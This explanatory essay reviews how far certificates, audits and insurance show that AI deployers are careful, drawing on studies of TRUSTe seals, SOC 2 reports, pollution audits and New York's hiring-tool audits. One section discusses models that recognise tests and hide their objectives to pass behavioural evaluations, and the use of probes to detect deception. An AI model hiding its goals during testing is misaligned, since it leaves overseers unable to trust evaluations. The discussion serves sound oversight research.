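In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include governance, quality monitoring, risk and bias assessment, and confidential reporting of safety events. They announced that a voluntary certification based on the guidance would follow. A hospital can follow the guidance without anybody checking, so an outsider should ask whether the hospital holds a certificate or only supports the principles.

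The Joint Commission has also offered a certification in the responsible use of health data since 2024. It covers how hospitals use patients' data for purposes other than treatment and does not assess whether their AI tools work. URAC, another American accreditor, launched a healthcare AI accreditation in 2025, with separate tracks for developers and for organisations that use AI. The second track is the relevant one for judging a hospital's diligence.

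Schemes such as ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 mostly certify processes. Partial exceptions include AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that involves technical tests and is linked to insurance. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed existing ways of governing AI and found none that combined basic governance requirements, independently verified evidence of good outcomes and a mark buyers could recognise. They compare AI with cars, which buyers trust because each model has passed tests of how it performs, not because the factory has good procedures.

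The complaint is fair, but a certificate for good processes could still be useful if careful organisations were more likely to have one. Studies of older schemes have tested whether they are, with very different results.

### Seals on websites

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified them for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared these sites with others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software visited websites automatically. One program gave a new email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. Another installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman then matched the results for about half a million popular websites to the certifiers' membership lists.

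According to SiteAdvisor's data, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of address, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms. These figures give the seal a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 for trustworthiness, so a visitor should have trusted a site slightly less for having it.

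A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Three of its 287 sites, or about 1%, were untrustworthy, compared with the seven expected at the rate for other sites. This difference was not statistically significant, and for sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate printed in Edelman's table is in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine seems to have avoided TRUSTe's problem, but these results are weak evidence that its seal identified trustworthy sites.

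Both certifiers charged large sites between $7,000 and $8,000 a year, so price does not explain the contrast. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, whereas BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe had also revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had not demanded a change in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. BBBOnLine's care also had drawbacks. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

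TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that all the others had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named had left the programme and that a third had appeared on its list by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that the two had held their seals for at least eight and thirteen months while behaving badly, and that the mistaken listing had lasted at least seventeen months. He disclosed a possible bias of his own, since he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

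TRUSTe was right that the study did not measure what the seal certified, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour, and for that purpose it was misleading. A buyer who treats a SOC 2 report as proof that a chatbot is accurate is making the same mistake as those visitors.

The seal also became less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's first 61 members was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of all 1,554 members were. Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. It fits his explanation that reputable early members gave the seal a good name and dubious sites then joined to benefit from it.

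### Safety certificates at workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was a management system standard for workplace safety and the basis of ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures but set no limit on bad outcomes. It is therefore a good test of whether meeting a process standard indicates anything about results.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel linked records from some of the world's largest certification bodies, covering 1995 to 2016, to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought safety management certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, the opposite of what Edelman found at TRUSTe.

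They then estimated the effect of certification itself by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how the two groups changed. For example, suppose injury and illness cases fell from 10 a year to 6 at a certified factory and from 10 to 7.5 at its match. They would attribute the difference between 7.5 and 6, a 20% reduction, to certification. Their actual estimates were a 20% reduction in all injury and illness cases and a 24% reduction in cases where the worker had to change jobs or have their duties restricted.

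Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. A new factory manager might repair the machines and apply for a certificate in the same year, and any drop in injuries from the repairs would then look like an effect of the certificate. The injury counts also come from employers, who may record fewer injuries once they have a certificate to protect. As with the banks' risk officers, it matters little to an outsider whether the certificate itself made the factory safer, but underreporting could make a factory look safer than it is.

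*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) found no overall effect at six manufacturers in north-western Iran, three of them certified. The six companies had 998 injuries between 1999 and 2009. At one certified company, the annual injury rate fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees to 4.9, but it had started falling before certification. The rates at the other two certified companies barely changed. Ghahramani and Summala suspected that departments did not report every injury, especially after certification.

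Their study is too small to contradict the American one. The two companies that did not improve had about seven and nine injuries a year, so a 20% reduction would have meant one or two fewer, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The study does show that a company may be no safer after certification than before, even if certified companies are safer on average.

The American result may also be too optimistic a guide to AI. Employers and auditors know what a workplace injury is, and American employers must by law record most serious ones. An auditor of an AI deployer often has no such record of errors, because nobody has noticed them.

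### Chemical plants and hospitals

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on safety and pollution. In its first decade the programme had neither outside verification nor explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

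Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the effects of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in 2000. They used the toxic emissions that plants had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that joined polluted more than others in the same lines of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. Membership was therefore a slightly bad sign, as the TRUSTe seal was. The industry association has required members to obtain outside certification since 2005, so the finding does not describe the current programme.

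Hospital accreditation involves far more checking. In 2018 Lam, Jha and colleagues compared 4,400 US hospitals in the *BMJ*. About three-quarters had accreditation from the Joint Commission or another private body, and state inspectors reviewed the rest. The study covered more than four million patients aged 65 or over. Among those with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's own threshold. Slightly fewer medical patients from accredited hospitals had to return to hospital (22.4% against 23.2%). Death rates after surgery were the same, at 2.4%, and patients rated the unaccredited hospitals slightly higher.

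The hospitals without accreditation had passed a government inspection instead, so the study compared two kinds of inspection. The small differences it found therefore do not mean that inspection is useless. But they give a patient little reason to prefer an accredited hospital, and they suggest that a certificate is a poor way to distinguish organisations when the alternatives have passed similar checks.

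### When a certificate separates the careful from the careless

The two marks that attracted worse organisations were TRUSTe's seal and Responsible Care. Their holders faced little outside checking and almost no risk of losing the mark. In the schemes that included inspections, holders were about as good as other organisations or better. Five schemes in four industries are too few to prove that inspection made the difference, but there is a simple reason to expect that it did.

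Suppose a certificate costs a deployer £60,000 over three years and brings in £50,000 of extra business a year. A careful deployer always passes, and gains £90,000. Whether a careless deployer should apply depends on its chance of passing and on how long it can keep the certificate:

| Scheme (invented figures) | Careless deployer's chance of passing | How long it keeps the certificate | Expected gain from applying |
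|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient inspection, no real surveillance | 90% | 3 years | £75,000 |
| Strict inspection, no real surveillance | 30% | 3 years | −£15,000 |
| Lenient inspection, real surveillance | 90% | 1 year | −£15,000 |

Either a strict inspection at the start or real surveillance afterwards is enough to keep the careless deployer away.

The more valuable a certificate is, the stricter the checks must be to deter careless deployers. If a certificate brought in £250,000 a year, a careless deployer with a 30% chance of passing would expect to gain £75,000 a year before costs, and would apply if applying cost less than that. The certificate would still be useful to an outsider. If all careful applicants passed and only 30% of careless ones did, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.3, enough to raise the probability that a certified deployer is careful from 50% to 77%. With a lenient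 inspection that passed 90% of careless applicants, the ratio would be 1.1, and the probability would rise only to 53%.

Outsiders can check whether a certifier turns applicants down if it publishes how many it has refused and names those whose certificates it has withdrawn. If a certifier promises success in advance, it is telling outsiders that applicants cannot fail.

### The Delve affair

A 2026 dispute over Delve raised the question of whether anyone had done the checking behind hundreds of SOC 2 reports. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

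In December 2025 an anonymous email told Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. Delve's chief executive acknowledged the exposure, blamed human error and described the files as drafts.

In *Delve*, published in March, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous employee of one of Delve's customers, analysed the leaked files. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, that audit firms signed them without proper checks, and that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the analysis, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak contained the same stock sentence about security software. DeepDelver also reports that all 259 Type II reports included the statement that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents because none had occurred,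 with the same word missing each time, and that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its system.

Delve denies wrongdoing. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that overlap between reports is normal because many companies adopt the same controls, that the templates come from auditors, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Delve also says that it does not fake evidence or sign reports, and that independent, licensed firms do the audits. In April its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign", and Delve accused DeepDelver of using fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

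Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, because honest auditors use templates too. The absence of incidents is also less damning than it looks. If each company had a 1% chance of a reportable incident during the audit period, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one. But according to DeepDelver, all 259 reports also stated that there had been no significant changes to people or their roles. If each company independently had even a 5% chance of such a change, the chance of none at all would be less than one in 500,000, so somebody almost certainly filled in that statement without checking.

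That still does not establish fraud. If the files were drafts, as Delve's chief executive said, an auditor might have replaced the standard text after doing the tests. The most important questions are therefore how the final, signed reports compare with the drafts and what evidence the auditors kept. A Delve customer could check by asking its auditor for the working papers on a few controls.

The consequences so far have been commercial. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave, and that Y Combinator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rivals. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. A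 hack of one of Delve's customers would not settle them either, because companies with sound reports also get hacked.

The AICPA has warned about the wider practice without ruling on Delve. One of its vice-presidents said in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms and do not apply the judgement the rules require. AICPA reviewers, who check accounting firms' work, are now watching firms that produce many SOC 2 reports.

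DeepDelver's account of what happened next is useful to buyers, whoever is right about the fraud. Some large customers accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for the documents behind it, such as the results of a test in which hired experts try to break into the company's systems. DeepDelver's employer had never had that test done, and it lost several sales.

### Checking a certificate

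An outsider should first find out who issued the certificate and who checks the issuer. For an ISO certificate, the accreditation body's website lists the certification bodies it has accredited and the standards each may certify. Accreditation for another standard, such as information security, does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001. For a SOC 2 report, Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises checking the accounting firm's independence, its licence and whether other accountants have reviewed its work. Plante Moran sells such audits, but an outsider can check most of this without buying anything. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that buyers should ask how many clients the accounting firm audits in a year and whether it has a business relationship with the company that supplied the compliance software. The number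 of clients matters because a firm with five accountants and 400 clients can't do much testing for each one.

A buyer should next check the certificate's scope statement. If a hospital group's certificate covers "the AI governance function at head office", the auditors may never have visited a ward. Suppliers often fall outside the scope too, and attackers can get in through them. In April 2026, attackers got into the internal systems of Vercel, a web infrastructure company, through Context.ai, an outside AI tool, according to the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026). Mercor, which provides training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach that followed an attack on the software LiteLLM, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A buyer should look for a list of the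 suppliers that the auditors left out and ask who checks them.

In a SOC 2 report, the accountant's opinion may be "qualified", which means that some controls failed badly enough to matter. Smaller failures appear as exceptions in the table of tests. A few exceptions with a believable explanation are reassuring, because they show that the auditor looked for failures. If the auditor "could not test" a control, the report provides no evidence that it worked, so a report with many untested controls contains less evidence than its length suggests. With an ISO certificate, an outsider can ask what nonconformities were found at the last surveillance visit and what the deployer did about them.

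Dates matter more for AI than for most things organisations certify, because a deployer can replace a model overnight. A Type II report for the year to March does not cover April. Even if an ISO certificate has two years left to run, an outsider should ask when the last surveillance visit took place and whether the deployer has changed its model since.

Finally, the outsider needs to know whether the auditors examined the AI system in question. Even a certificate that names the system may be based on a sample of other systems. The deployer can settle this by producing the risk assessment the auditors saw for that system and its latest test results. IANS suggests picking five to ten controls at random and asking for the evidence behind each one, whereas some buyers in DeepDelver's account did not check even two or three.

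## Independent audits and outside testing

Outsiders may see a certificate or the results of a test or an audit. A certificate shows that an organisation met a standard's requirements. A test measures how a system behaves. An *audit* is an examination by a party independent of the deployer that ends in a stated conclusion, usually about whether a claim is true or whether the organisation followed a rule.

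Suppose a robotaxi operator says its staff respond within 30 seconds whenever a car gets stuck. A tester could stage 200 breakdowns and time the responses. An auditor could pick real breakdowns from the past year, read the logs, interview the night shift and look for signs that somebody had deleted records of slow responses. A certificate might show only that the operator has a procedure for stuck cars. Companies use "independently assessed" to describe all three, so an outsider should ask what the assessor examined and concluded.

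### The terms of an audit

As with certificates, the organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits for frontier laboratories in which auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between laboratories and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

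Access limits what an auditor can find. An auditor who sees only the public product can learn little more than a customer could with enough time. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see inside the model, read governance records, check how the company allocates its computing power and interview staff. At a hospital, the equivalent would be access to the error log, the monitoring reports and the people who respond to the alerts.

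An organisation that sets the criteria for its own audit can exclude awkward questions. The outside investigators whom OpenAI let in after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so their report could not fault those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to choose their own measures and widen the audit's scope when they find a problem.

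Few companies would publish a full audit report, because it may contain trade secrets or describe security weaknesses. A redacted version can still give the audit's scope, its conclusion and the reasons for it, while the board receives the full report. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors but have no power over the conclusion.

An AI audit can go out of date within days or weeks, for example when a vendor replaces the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

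### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

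Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. When independent teams measured the same pollutants at the same places, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

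Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. So out of 100 plants, 93 passed but only 41 were within the limit. Even if all 41 passed, a plant with a clean audit had a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random. The likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.1, so the audits were almost worthless as a signal.

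Duflo and colleagues then changed the system together with the state regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
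4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

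Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits might have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Some parts of an AI audit, such as judging whether managers listen to the safety team, are harder to repeat than a chimney reading.

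Other parts of an audit are easy to repeat. For example, thirty hospitals could pay into a common fund that assigned each of them an auditor and paid a second firm to re-read a fifth of the scans the auditor had checked. A hospital that joined could no longer choose a friendly auditor, which would matter more to a careless hospital than to a careful one. An outsider who finds no such scheme can at least ask who else bid for the audit, whether the fee would cover the work described, and whether anyone repeated part of it.

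### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 is a rare example of an audit law that applies to deployers, in this case employers. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* states that employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

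The auditor calculates *impact ratios*. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires the employer only to publish the result. The city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

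*Null Compliance* (2024) measured what applicants could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audits, including two that employers supplied when asked, and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mainly companies that recruit Cornell graduates or offer well-known internships, so other employers may behave differently.

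The study could not show that any particular employer had broken the law, so it does not establish that 95% of them did. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could therefore need an audit when another using identical software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and applicants can't see how it weighs the scores.

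A missing audit can't be counted as a breach, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. An employer with no posted audit might use no AI, might have decided that its tool was outside the law, or might never have heard of the law. It might also have had an audit and kept the results private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

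Suppose half of the 391 employers were careful and, generously, that all 18 with an audit were in that half. An employer without an audit would still have a 48% chance of being careful, so an applicant could infer almost nothing from the lack of one. The same problem was milder in Gujarat, where about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year. Those plants usually claimed to be exempt, even though the penalty for not filing could be closure.

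The audits that employers did publish looked remarkably good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

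Keeping a bad result secret could cost an employer less than publishing it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much larger case. Publishing a poor result is therefore a real risk, so an applicant may reasonably trust an employer that does so and explains what it changed more than an employer with no audit.

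Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who can't tell whether the law covers a tool have little reason to complain. The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's work, covering July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The review, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

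With a small change to the law, the city could have made an employer's silence much more informative by requiring every employer to file one of three statements: that it used no such tool, that it used one outside the law's scope (with the reason), or that it had attached an audit. Failing to file would then be a breach. An applicant or a union can ask an employer for the same statement today. "Our lawyers concluded that the law does not apply" is a useful answer, because it confirms that the employer uses a tool.

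Even a posted audit may describe other employers' applicants. Several employers that shared a vendor published the same report, so the 18 audits contained only 13 different reports. The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), designed for frontier laboratories, so that outsiders can see how much an auditor had to take on trust.

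| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company; conclusions mainly concern one system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements; also covers company-wide risks | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
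| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

AAL-1 is the recommended starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Only AAL-4 can rule out significant deception, so a dishonest laboratory could still mislead its auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the only levels available today. A good report at either level is therefore stronger evidence when the laboratory has been honest about its past incidents.

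Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors are needed even when a laboratory publishes long documents about each model, because published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test. It also seldom lets readers judge whether the results apply outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld the bad ones. Much of the missing detail is confidential for good reasons, and most readers could not interpret it anyway, which is much the same reason financial auditors exist. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

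Outsiders can also use the levels to question an ordinary deployer. If an auditor has approved a hospital's AI scan reader, an outsider can ask which facts the auditor checked and which came from the hospital or its vendor. An auditor who recalculated the error rate from a spreadsheet the hospital supplied has checked the arithmetic, but not whether somebody left out the difficult cases.

### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

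An auditor with extensive access may still rely on tests of how a model behaves. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests are good evidence for some claims and poor evidence for others. Testers can measure bias or robustness, and they can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. But they can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during the test gives the same answers as a model that has none.

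If an honest model passes every test, and a deceptive one recognises the tests and also passes every time, the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing is no evidence of honesty. A thousand more tests of the same kind would not change that. But if the deceptive model had an independent 1% chance of giving itself away in each test, 300 tests would catch it about 95% of the time. The disagreement is therefore about how well models can recognise a test and behave consistently once they have. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers distinguished tests from real use.

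Evidence from inside the model could help. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical tool that detects patterns in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged responses would be honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to be relied on alone.

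Outside auditors rarely get the access that governance rules seem to assume. Seth and Sankarapu call this difference the *audit gap*, and they found it in all seven of the laws and frameworks they examined most closely. They judged California's SB 53 to have the widest gap, because it concerns catastrophic risks that nobody can check properly from outside the model. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and the paper argues for one side.

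For most deployers the problem is small. The important claims about a scan reader or a CV tool concern error rates and differences between groups, and ordinary tests can check both. The problem matters much more at a laboratory that lets AI agents work on its own computers. If an auditor there concludes that a model "showed no sign of deception in testing", a careful reader should not shorten this to "the model is not deceptive".

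### Auditors for the laboratories

Several outside organisations test frontier models before release. Seth and Sankarapu name the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as well as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, all of which work through voluntary arrangements with developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the terms of this access are rarely public, and the developer can strongly influence when testing happens, what it covers and what gets published. An outsider reading about such a test should check which model version was tested, how many days the testers had, and whether they could publish without the developer's approval.

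Illinois has the first American state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026 and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law will not cover a hospital or an employer that merely uses a model.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

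The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
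| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the December deadline carries no penalty, and Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor is also a month before the deadline for having any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and the board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything.

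The auditor's job has also become less clear. The September accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for an auditor to "monitor model safety". A firm could arguably do that by running a few tests on each new model, without looking at the company's controls.

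Since all six companies have made the same promise, an outsider can't use the promise to tell them apart, and a company could keep it by signing a contract with a lenient firm on New Year's Eve. A refusal or a missed deadline would be more informative, because hiring somebody is so easy. To give the appointment itself some weight, a company could publish:

- the auditor's name, its fee, and any other work it does for the company;
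- a fixed term, so that the company can't dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding;
- the records, staff and models the auditor may see, including models that the company uses only internally;
- the criteria, with a statement of who wrote them;
- a date for the first report, and a commitment to publish at least the conclusion even if it is bad;
- the model versions the report will cover, and the changes that would make it lapse;
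- the name of a second firm that will repeat part of the work.

A company is least likely to offer the last item, and the Gujarat experiment gives the best reason to ask for it. A company that has not yet chosen its auditor can still agree to most of the other items before the end of December. Customers with large contracts are in a good position to ask, as are insurers that want an audit before they offer cover.

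## Insurance and what an insurer's decision reveals

An insurer has a stronger reason than an auditor to find out how careful a deployer is. An insurer that misjudges a deployer has to pay the deployer's claims, while an auditor usually gets paid whether or not its conclusion is right.

Suppose a careful chatbot operator has a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim and a careless one has a 5% chance. An insurer can expect to pay an average of $10,000 a year for the careful operator and $50,000 for the careless one. If it charges both $20,000, it can expect to lose $30,000 a year on the careless operator, so it could reasonably spend several thousand dollars to tell them apart.

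This reasoning is weaker for small policies. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) puts the median loss from a data breach at $170,000 and its frequency at about 0.015 a year for information firms. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of $2,550 a year. Properly inspecting every such customer could easily cost an insurer more than paying their claims, so insurers will usually rely on a form.

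### How underwriting works

*Underwriting* is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. The deployer, usually with a broker's help, completes an application and a questionnaire. The underwriter may ask for evidence, such as test results, and then declines or offers terms.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Application and questionnaire | The deployer describes its systems, safeguards and past incidents, and signs the answers | Nothing, unless the deployer shares a copy |
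| Evidence | The underwriter reads test results, scans systems from outside or interviews staff | Almost nothing |
| Decision | The insurer accepts or declines | An acceptance, but hardly ever a refusal |
| Price | The insurer sets the premium | Sometimes the insurer's pricing formula, but not the deployer's premium |
| Limit | The insurer caps what it will pay | Yes, on a certificate of insurance |
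| Deductible | The deployer agrees to bear the first part of each loss | Sometimes |
| Conditions | The deployer accepts duties, such as reporting claims promptly | Only in the policy itself |
| Exclusions | The insurer removes some kinds of loss from the cover | Only in the policy itself |

Deployers often give customers a *certificate of insurance*, a short summary that names the insurer and gives the dates and limits but usually leaves out the parts of the policy that matter most for AI. Insurers' pricing formulas are sometimes public because American states require many insurers to file them. For *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson extracted cyber insurance prices from the filings of 26 insurers.

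The signed insurance application may be the most useful document for an outsider, because a deployer risks more by exaggerating there than on its website. The insurer's lawyers are certain to reread the application after a claim, according to Reed Smith's *What to remember when completing a cyber insurance application* (2023), and the company can lose its cover over a misstatement. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel an Illinois electronics company's policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to require a second proof of identity at login. The company agreed to the cancellation.

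### The market in late 2026

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, which insurers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary business policies covered hacking losses that insurers had not priced. Insurers responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies, and are now doing much the same for AI, but faster.

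In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes all of these when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed work. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but that nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use them.

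The exclusions define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. This definition clearly covers a customer-service chatbot but probably not a scan reader that produces only a risk score, although a lawyer could argue that a score is a "response".

According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, several insurers have added their own broader, "absolute" exclusions to policies that cover company directors or claims by employees. These exclusions can apply to any use of AI. An employer whose CV tool discriminates would normally claim on its employment practices policy, so an absolute exclusion there could leave the employer without cover even if its other policies are generous. Fenwick, a law firm, considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for now, but cyber policies mainly concern hacking and data breaches,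 not bad answers from AI.

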